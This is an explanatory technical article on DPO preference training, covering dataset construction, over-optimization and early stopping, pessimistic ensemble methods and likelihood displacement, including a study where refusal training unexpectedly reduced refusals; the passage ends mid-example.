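Here π_chosen and π_rejected are the frequencies of an answer among the dataset's chosen and rejected answers. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and that 60% of the chosen answers, 40% of the rejected answers and 50% of the reference policy's answers are good. With a beta of 1, the ideal policy writes good answers 69% of the time. With the usual beta of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, far above the 60% rate among the chosen answers.

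A related argument is that good answers must at least appear in the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in a pair. This holds only if each answer's probability can change independently of the others. When they updated a real language model on one pair, an answer similar to the chosen one also became more probable. Delta learning depends on this kind of spillover because the model must learn to write better answers than any in the dataset.

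The two sides give developers fairly compatible advice. If answers clearly better than the model's own are available, they should be the chosen ones. If not, weaker answers can still help if there is a clear gap in quality between the two in each pair.

### The trouble with using only two models

Taking every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another has a drawback: the policy can learn to tell the two models apart instead of learning what makes an answer good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single habit gives away. Someone who looks only at whether an answer has a certain feature, and guesses when that doesn't settle the matter, can identify the chosen answer with this accuracy:

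accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

Each p is the rate at which one of the two models uses the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an Olmo 2 preference dataset and replaced the answers. The next table shows the gains from DPO, averaged over four trained models and seven benchmarks.

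| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | +0.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | +0.5 |
| Olmo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | +1.0 |
| Original dataset (many models and a judge) | 55% | +2.5 |

The Qwen3 pairs, with their large length gaps, did worst. But the Olmo 2 pairs had no such gap and still did much worse than the original dataset, so length can't be the whole explanation. Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. They trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected GSM8K answers using only features such as bold text, bullet points and LaTeX symbols. The classifier scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one of the Olmo 2 pairs and 100% of the time for another pair of models (its AUROC), compared with 50% for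 guessing.

During training, the implicit reward also ranked single-pair data correctly far more often than the original data, although benchmark scores improved less. We would expect this if the policy were learning giveaways, but it doesn't prove it, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain.

Mixing more models without a judge raised the average gain. Drawing each pair at random from the same models raised it from 0.4 to about 0.7, and using a pool of nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, raised it to 1.0. But the larger pool also brought in weaker models for the rejected answers, so the first comparison is the cleaner test of variety, and the improvement there was small.

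Some of the rejected answers may have been too good. Olmo 2 1B Instruct solves 67.5% of GSM8K problems and Gemma 2 9B solves 79.5%, while none of the four trained models solved more than 55%. The Qwen 2.5 pairs that hurt the Tülu model had a similar problem. But this doesn't explain the ranking in the table, because Olmo 2 32B over 1B was the best of the five pairs.

It's not clear why Geng and colleagues got so much better results than Curci and colleagues. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, Geng and colleagues' pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B matched the official Olmo 2 preference data, averaging 55.0 against 54.8. On the 1-billion-parameter SFT version, Curci and colleagues gained 4.8 points with the original dataset and lost 0.1 on average with single pairs. They also found that single-pair data needed lower learning rates, and that a rate of 1e-6 often did serious damage. The two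 studies used different models to write the answers and students of different sizes, and either difference could matter. A developer who can afford a judge would probably do best to combine both kinds of pairs, as the Olmo 3 developers did.

### Which open datasets help

Many developers start from a public dataset instead of building their own. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained two SFT models on each of five of these datasets with the same settings and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. The ORPO mix is a dataset that shares its name with the ORPO loss.

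| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The Tülu 3 dataset performed best of the five compared here, and did so again on six other models. It is also much larger than the others, so some of its lead may come from longer training. Code-Preference-Pairs had a narrower benefit. It raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, more than any other dataset, but lowered its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 55.0% to 45.1%.

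Djuhera and colleagues then scored every answer with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs are probably mislabelled, and others may contain answers of nearly equal quality.

They used these scores to build a smaller dataset, UltraMix. The first version kept pairs with well-written prompts that weren't very easy, where the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a reasonably high score. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than Tülu 3. UltraMix did about as well as the Tülu 3 data, with differences of −0.5 to +0.9 points across the eight models.

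The filter had removed too many information requests and reasoning problems, and both models did worse than with Tülu 3 at following instructions and coding. Djuhera and colleagues added back 17,000 math and coding pairs, along with 3,000 information and reasoning pairs that had less polished prompts. The final version has 190,000 pairs and beat Tülu 3 on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

That gain may be somewhat inflated, since Djuhera and colleagues revised the mix after seeing its scores on the same benchmarks. The first version is a fairer estimate of what reward filtering achieves by itself, which is similar results with about a third less data. Improving on those results required accounting for which skills the filter was removing from the data.

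### Checking a dataset before training

A developer can look for the most common problems in a few hours, without training a language model. It's best to run each check separately for chat, math, code and any other large category. If one model uses more bullet points than the other in chat but fewer in math, the two differences can cancel in the overall average, even though bullet points still predict the label within each category.

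It helps to measure how often the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and the median difference in length. In the judged dataset from the study by Curci and colleagues, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, which is a reasonable point of comparison. A figure above 80% is a warning sign, especially for chat. For hard math problems, a longer chosen answer may just contain more of the necessary reasoning. The Olmo 3 developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in their chat and multi-turn pairs. This shortened the model's answers and lowered its math scores after DPO, but the model ended up better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

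DPO gains little from pairs whose answers are nearly identical, and training on them can lower the probability of the chosen answer. One way to find such pairs is to score both answers with a reward model not used for labelling and look for differences close to zero. Most pairs in HelpSteer have differences this small. In some Code-Preference-Pairs examples, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one only adds comments. Similar wording alone isn't a good reason to delete a pair, though. In Lambert's example, two descriptions of the ocean differ only in capitalization, which is what the prompt asked about.

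A logistic regression can test whether style alone predicts which answers are chosen. Its inputs record whether each answer has bold text, headings, bullet points, numbered lists or a special marker before the final result, but nothing about its content. An AUROC near 50% on unseen prompts means these features reveal almost nothing about which answers are chosen. If it is close to 100%, the next step is to check which features the classifier relies on. The difference may be legitimate if the prompt asked for that format. Otherwise, regenerating some of the answers with other models can reduce it, as can having a judge pick the chosen answer so that the same model doesn't always win.

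## What happens when DPO training runs long

Even with good pairs, a developer has to decide when to stop training. The DPO loss on the training pairs nearly always keeps falling, so it can't be used to choose a stopping point. In some experiments the model's answers keep improving for three epochs, while in others they get worse before the first epoch is over.

### What "long" means

A training run can be called long because it has many epochs, many distinct pairs, or a large final KL divergence from the reference. Three epochs over 64,000 pairs and one epoch over 192,000 pairs both take 1,500 steps with batches of 128. But in the first run the model sees every pair three times and can memorize the labels, while in the second it sees each pair only once. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, which can't be determined from the number of epochs or pairs.

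How far DPO moves the policy from the reference model depends on the learning rate and beta as well as the number of epochs. One epoch with a high learning rate and a small beta can move the policy further than three epochs with a low learning rate and a large beta.

Over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting. A model overfits when it does better on its training pairs than on new pairs of the same kind, and a developer can detect this by comparing the two losses. In over-optimization, the policy's answers get worse while the training objective keeps improving, and a developer has to sample answers and judge them to detect it.

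Memorizing the training data and writing worse answers can each happen without the other. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain a decline. A model may also memorize every training label and still write better answers than before.

### The hump in win rates

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues published the founding study of over-optimization in DPO, which is also the source of the null-space argument. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs for one epoch. They compared three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven betas for each. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

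For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the loosely constrained runs did best after only 25% of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs (180 steps). The learning rate took 150 steps to warm up, so these runs peaked soon after it reached its full value. After the peak, their KL divergence kept growing and their win rate declined.

A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 points, so a dip in any single run is weak evidence of a real decline. The decline is credible because it recurs across many runs, and it also appeared in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on dialogue data. The smallest Pythia model moved furthest from its reference model and started to decline almost at once. The largest declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization.

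Rafailov and colleagues fitted these results with a formula from earlier research on reward models in RLHF:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and b is not DPO's beta. R is quality, measured by win rate. R is zero when d is zero, so it is easiest to think of it as the gain over the starting policy.

To find the peak, set the slope, a − b log d − b, to zero:

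d_peak = exp(a/b − 1)

R_peak = b × d_peak

If a is three times b, for example, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. Measuring d in units of its peak value makes the constants disappear:

R(d) / R_peak = x(1 − log x), where x = d / d_peak

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
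| Equal | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

The curve is broad near its peak, so a developer doesn't need to stop at exactly the ideal KL divergence. A run that stops at half or twice that value still gets more than 90% of the maximum gain. But a run that reaches 7.4 times that value is no better than the SFT model, and beyond that it is worse.

The hump is better established than this formula. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The constants also vary between models, so the formula can't predict the peak for a new model without trial runs.

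### More epochs and more pairs

More recent models show a similar rise and fall over several epochs. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three SFT models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. After each epoch, a Llama 3 70B judge compared the trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with the starting model's answers. With all three starting models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped substantially.

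The Olmo 3 developers saw a decline without repeating any pairs, when they trained for one epoch on datasets of different sizes. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more data either didn't help or lowered the scores. The score on AIME 2024, a math test, had not levelled off at that point. The best amount of data therefore depended on the skill, and the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

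Other developers got better results from longer training. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *ZEPHYR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback for one to three epochs. After one epoch, the implicit reward already ranked every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. But the model trained for three epochs performed best. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 after one epoch, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 90.6%, compared with 86.1%. That early version of AlpacaEval used a weaker reference model than later versions and did not correct for length, so longer answers may account for some of the AlpacaEval gain.

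The gain also depended on how long the SFT stage ran. When Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

The other favourable case is a narrow task. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, taught a chatbot to avoid whatever topic its instructions ruled out, such as questions about American universities when the chatbot serves applicants to British ones. Their dataset has 162,000 conversations. In each pair, the rejected answer mentions the forbidden topic and the chosen answer is a rewrite that avoids it. A 7-billion-parameter model avoided the topic 65.6% of the time before DPO, and 80.2%, 81.2% and 82.8% after one, two and three epochs. Castricato and colleagues considered the later gains marginal and kept the one-epoch model.

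| Models | What increased | Measure of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Steps within one epoch | Win rate against dataset summaries | Loosely constrained runs peak within 25% of the epoch |
| Mistral, Zephyr and Llama, 7B to 8B | Epochs | Win rate against the starting model | A rise for a few epochs, then a fall |
| Olmo 3 | Distinct pairs | Separate benchmarks | Chat and puzzles peak at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, math later |
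| Zephyr 7B | Epochs | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | Best after three epochs |
| OpenHermes 7B | Epochs | Share of forbidden topics avoided | Small gains up to three epochs |

The number of epochs alone can't explain the difference. Barla and colleagues used the same dataset and the same beta (0.1) as Tunstall and colleagues, and one of their starting models was a Mistral SFT model that the Zephyr team published. The two papers' results may not conflict, because three epochs could fall within the "first few" during which win rates rose.

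The learning rate probably matters more. Barla and colleagues used 1e-5, twenty times the peak rate for Zephyr. But they trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher rate, so their policies may not have changed twenty times as fast. Two Tülu 3 runs give a cleaner comparison because they differed only in the learning rate. After three epochs of length-normalized DPO, the run with the lower rate scored 2.7 points higher.

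The topic-avoidance runs may have levelled off without declining because they used a high beta. Castricato and colleagues set it to 0.5 to preserve the model's other abilities, and they suggest this is why the later epochs changed so little. At 0.5, the gradient fades after the model has moved much less from the reference model than it would at the usual 0.1.

Testing only whether the model avoids a topic can also miss side effects. Those pairs taught avoidance, so a model that avoided the topic in duller or less helpful answers would still pass. Castricato and colleagues found little change in general ability when they checked their final models, but those models had one epoch of DPO, so the checks can't reveal any harm from the second and third epochs. A broad chat test is more likely to pick up side effects.

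The evidence doesn't establish a single cause of the degradation, but the KL divergence a run reaches seems a better candidate than its number of epochs, because it would account for the effects of both the learning rate and beta. To test this, researchers would need to report KL divergence alongside win rate for runs like Zephyr's, which would show where those runs stopped on the curve of win rate against KL divergence.

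### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest features for DPO to exaggerate. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarization and dialogue. The chosen answers in the two datasets were only about 8% and 5% longer on average than the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as both the chosen and rejected answers.

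The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. A developer who checked for length bias only on the preference pairs would have missed the bias.

Park and colleagues propose a small change to the loss:

loss = −log σ( margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

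If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 0.2, which lowers the gradient weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.45. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.55. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which length couldn't explain the preference than from pairs in which it could.

They trained dialogue models with and without this penalty for two epochs. Plain DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first 10% of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. Further training increased only the length and the KL divergence. With the penalty, length hardly changed at first and the win rate improved steadily. The final model trained with the penalty had a higher win rate than plain DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

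Park and colleagues suspect that plain DPO peaked early because its answers quickly became longer, which the GPT-4 judge favored, while the model failed to learn subtler features of good answers. If so, part of the early gain didn't reflect better answers. Their results also show that distance from the reference isn't harmful in itself. Some penalized runs with small betas moved further from the reference than plain runs with a beta of 0.5 and produced answers of the same average length, but had win rates up to about 20 points higher.

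Length can't fully explain over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same length penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization runs, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the decline may even have been worse. They also found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of a policy's own answers best for the smallest model and for runs that stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference. Removing one such feature still leaves others for DPO to exaggerate, such as formatting or a particular tone.

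### Why a lower loss can go with worse answers

Barla and colleagues found that the lowest loss on held-out pairs was a poor criterion for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training). In their runs, checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often had better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss would have given up some of the gain. Mahadik and colleagues likewise found in their Qwen3 experiments that held-out loss was a poor guide to the best settings.

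One reason is that the loss depends on how confident the implicit reward is as well as on how often it is right. Suppose it ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and further training makes every margin larger without changing any ranking. If all margins have the same size, the loss changes as follows:

| Size of every margin | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.624 |
| 0.85 | 0.611 |
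| 2 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 1.218 |

The loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 8.5 at a beta of 0.1. Beyond that margin, the added loss on the 30% of rankings that are wrong outweighs the reduction on the rest. The calculation doesn't involve the answers the policy writes, so there is no reason to expect their quality to peak when the loss is lowest. Stopping at the lowest loss is too early if the answers are still improving, which fits what Barla and colleagues observed, and too late if they have already started to decline.

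The loss also covers only the answers in the dataset, while a win rate measures the answers the policy writes. By the null-space argument, fitting the dataset answers leaves other answers largely unconstrained.

The implicit reward's ranking accuracy has the same weakness. In the summarization runs with IPO, Rafailov and colleagues found a weak correlation between this accuracy and the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not help identify the better policy.

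They also offer an explanation for why small betas make the problem worse. One can view a DPO policy as assigning a value, Q, to each possible next token. The value of a partial answer then combines the values of everything that could come next:

V = β × log( sum of exp(Q/β) over all next tokens )

The sum includes tokens that never follow that text in the data, so the network has to extrapolate their values. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, all with a true value of zero, and the network overestimates the value of an unseen one by 1. This error raises V by 0.45 when beta is 1 and by 0.89 when beta is 0.1. A smaller beta therefore passes more of the error back to earlier tokens, which makes the model more likely to choose tokens that lead to bad continuations. This interpretation fits the faster decline of the low-beta runs, but the experiments did not test it directly.

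### Stopping on the win rate

Developers can check the quality of a model's answers during training by measuring its win rate. Barla and colleagues reject early stopping partly because they consider this impossible, which seems too strong. Their evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter model on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about half an hour on one recent GPU, while an epoch of DPO took about 3.6 hours. Testing once per epoch would therefore add about 14% to the training time, and using fewer prompts would take less time.

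Because the KL curve has a broad peak, saving checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, such as after 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps, would probably capture one close enough to the peak. Equally spaced checkpoints tend to miss an early peak and use most of the evaluation budget on the later part of the run.

The main danger in choosing a checkpoint is picking one that scored well by chance. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the highest of ten similar checkpoints may lead only because of noise. The developer needs a second set of prompts to estimate the chosen checkpoint's quality fairly. The judge's bias toward long answers can also distort the choice, so a length-controlled win rate is safer than a raw one. A general-purpose model also needs tests of other skills, since Olmo 3's chat scores peaked at a different point from its math scores.

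A checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't quite the same as the end of a shorter run, because the shorter run's learning rate has usually fallen close to zero by then, which tends to let the model settle. The Olmo 3 developers trained complete runs on different amounts of data and chose among those. This takes more compute than saving checkpoints, but it tests the model that the developer would release.

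Lowering the learning rate or raising beta takes even less effort, and either can delay the decline. But if either change is too large, training ends while the policy is still improving.

### Reweighting the pairs

Early stopping limits all movement away from the reference model, while other remedies are meant to limit only the movement that the data don't support.

Importance weighting adjusts for the difference between the answers in the dataset and those the current policy would write. If the pairs came from the reference policy, multiplying each pair's loss by the following weight makes the average behave as if the current policy had written them:

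w = [π(chosen) × π(rejected)] / [π_ref(chosen) × π_ref(rejected)]

If a pair's log ratios have fallen to −5 and −10, its weight is e⁻¹⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, so it has almost no further influence. Plain DPO would keep widening the margin between these two answers, even though the policy has nearly stopped generating them.

The weights can also become very large. If the log ratios are 2 and 3, the weight is about 148, and a few such pairs can dominate a batch. A practical version has to cap the weights, which gives up some of the correction. The formula is wrong when other models wrote the answers, as in UltraFeedback, because the denominator should then contain those models' probabilities. Weighting also can't add answers that the dataset lacks, so the developer has to sample new ones from the policy.

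### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A pessimistic method treats an answer as worse than it looks when the data say little about it. The theory behind such methods uses a measure of how well the dataset covers a given policy:

C = sum over all answers of π(y)² / π_data(y)

Here π_data is the frequency of each answer in the dataset. In a toy problem from Barla and colleagues, three answers make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second is the best. A policy that always gives the second answer has a C of 1/0.93, or about 1.1, while one that always gives the third has a C of about 33. The guarantees for pessimistic methods depend only on how well the data covers the good policy we hope to match. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy, because DPO may overrate an answer that hardly appears in the data.

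Chi-squared preference optimization is pessimistic because it adds a stricter penalty for moving away from the reference. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 50%, the ratio is 500. That answer contributes about 3.1 to the KL divergence but 250 to the chi-squared average. Training therefore requires very strong evidence to make a rare answer common.

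The chi-squared method works well if answers that are rare under the reference are also rare in the data. In the toy problem, it beat DPO when the reference matched the data. Barla and colleagues then gave it a reference that put 99.95% of its probability on a bad answer. The method failed because it treated the best answer as unreliable, even though that answer made up 93% of the data. The mismatch is less extreme with UltraFeedback, but its answers came from models other than the reference, so the guarantee no longer applies.

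### Ensembles and their cost

Barla and colleagues designed their own method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), for datasets of that kind. It works as follows:

1. Split the pairs into L equal parts, with L between 2 and 4 in the language model experiments.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share one frozen model and differ only in a small set of added parameters.
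3. To write an answer, compute every policy's probability for each possible next token. Keep the lowest of these probabilities, then rescale them so that they sum to 1.

Suppose one policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a second gives them 30%, 20% and 50%. The ensemble takes the lower probability for each token, which gives 30%, 20% and 10%, and rescales these to 50%, 33% and 17%. C was the second policy's most likely token, but the ensemble gives it only 17% because the first policy gave it 10%. An error that only one policy learned from its share of the data therefore has less influence on the answer.

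With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. Two policies were enough for the 7B models, while Llama needed three. Using more than two hurt the 7B models, probably because each policy had less data to learn from. The win rates below compare each method's best epoch with the starting model. The third method adds a small SFT term to the DPO loss.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with SFT term |
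|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points, but each figure comes from a single training seed. A simpler partial explanation for its stability over epochs is that each policy gets fewer updates per epoch. Each policy sees only its own share of the data, so with three policies and the same batch size, each makes as many updates in three epochs as plain DPO makes in one. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of steps would show how much of the benefit comes from combining the policies.

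The theory offers limited support at this scale. The proof covers problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. For 200-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives an ensemble size of more than 15,000 policies. The experiments used at most four, so the guarantee does not cover them and the evidence for their success is empirical.

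Training an ensemble of four policies on four GPUs cut the time per epoch from 3.6 hours to 0.9, so total compute stayed about the same. Each policy adds parameters equal to roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of the model, so memory use grows only slightly.

Generating text with PEPO takes more compute, because every token requires a pass through each policy. The version that follows the theory most closely draws a whole answer from a single policy, then accepts or rejects it. After several epochs of training, it rejected nearly every answer. Evaluating it on AlpacaEval took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version.

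A developer only has to choose a DPO checkpoint once, but an ensemble uses extra compute every time someone uses the model. To justify that compute, PEPO has to outperform the best checkpoint of a well-tuned DPO run, because outperforming one that trained for too long only shows the value of stopping earlier.

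## Why the probability of preferred answers falls

During DPO training, the chosen answers often become less probable even while the loss keeps falling. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks an extreme case where GPT-2 Medium was trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The table gives average log-probabilities.

| Epoch | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
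|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

After training, the model separates the chosen and rejected answers far more sharply, but the average log-probability of the chosen answers has dropped by 61. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a decrease in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.

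When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. Suppose the chosen answer is "Yes". If the probability moves to lowercase "yes", the meaning stays the same, and Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign. If it moves to "No", they call it catastrophic. The chosen answer's probability may fall by the same amount in both cases, so a developer has to read the model's outputs to tell them apart.

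### How lowering one answer lowers another

At each position, a language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, and the token's score is the dot product of the two lists. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

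Training can widen the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens by shifting the hidden embedding along the difference between their output weight vectors. This shift also changes the scores of other tokens, because every score is computed from the same hidden embedding. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out of the difference, which may then have little to do with the chosen token. Other tokens whose vectors point in that direction gain probability, and because probabilities must sum to one, the remaining tokens lose it, possibly including the chosen one.

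Suppose the only possible answers are "No", "Never" and "Yes", and a pair prefers "No" to "Never". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hidden embedding be a single number, and give each token a single fixed number for how strongly it denies something: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". "Never" has the higher number, so the model can widen the gap only by lowering the hidden embedding. Lowering it by 1 has this effect:

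| Token | Role | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Chosen | −2 | 80% | 12.7% |
| Never | Rejected | −3 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Yes | Neither | +2 | 10% | 86.7% |

The DPO loss has fallen because the preferred answer, "No", went from 8 times to about 22 times as probable as the rejected answer, "Never". But the model now usually answers "Yes".

A real hidden embedding has thousands of dimensions, and training also changes each token's list of numbers, which directly raises the chosen token's probability. That probability therefore doesn't always fall. Razin and colleagues prove that it falls faster the more the chosen token's list resembles the rejected token's, and the more the lists of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two lists.

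The same conflict arises between whole answers, which share words as well as internal representations. Write g for the gradient of an answer's log-probability. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair:

change in log π(chosen) ∝ |g(chosen)|² − g(chosen) · g(rejected)

The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen answer, and the second from lowering the probability of the rejected answer. If the two gradients overlap enough, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen answer becomes less probable.

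*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap for an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback test pairs. It was positive in 71.4% of them, which means that lowering the probability of the rejected answer alone would also lower that of the chosen answer in those pairs. Some pairs in the dataset are very similar. In one, both answers describe Dan getting a coke out of the cooler in nearly the same sentence, but only the chosen answer includes the words "the protagonist".

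### Training on a single prompt

Earlier explanations for displacement included limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, and the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement still happens when most of these factors are absent. They used prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. After an epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, and the second in each row is the lowest value during training.

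| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
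| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space. The largest fall in the table, from 99% to 3%, was therefore harmless, while some smaller falls moved probability to answers with the opposite meaning. The falls were harmful when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues saw similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO, so displacement can occur without SFT or DPO's logistic loss.

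### A score for risky pairs

To find the pairs most likely to cause displacement in a real dataset, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings at all positions of an answer and call the total H. The score is:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|²

The score has the same form as the gradient formula with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

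They sorted UltraFeedback by this score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these drops. Similarity has to be measured inside the model, where two answers can be alike even if they are worded quite differently.

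The score also depends on length. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues use a version that corrects for length when filtering.

### When training to refuse makes a model comply

The most worrying result comes from a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more often. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two answers from the model, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

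| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These are rates on the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models complied more often even though the data contained no pair with a harmful answer ranked above a refusal. The cause seems to be that the models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. The data therefore resemble the preference for "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another made the models less likely to refuse in general.

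Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. DPO on this set raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rate fell again. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so for this task a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs, without computing the score.

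### The squeezing effect

Besides similarity between answers, displacement can also result from pushing down an answer that is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. A training step that lowers one token's probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token's score therefore rises the most, and after normalization the other tokens can lose probability.

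Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1:

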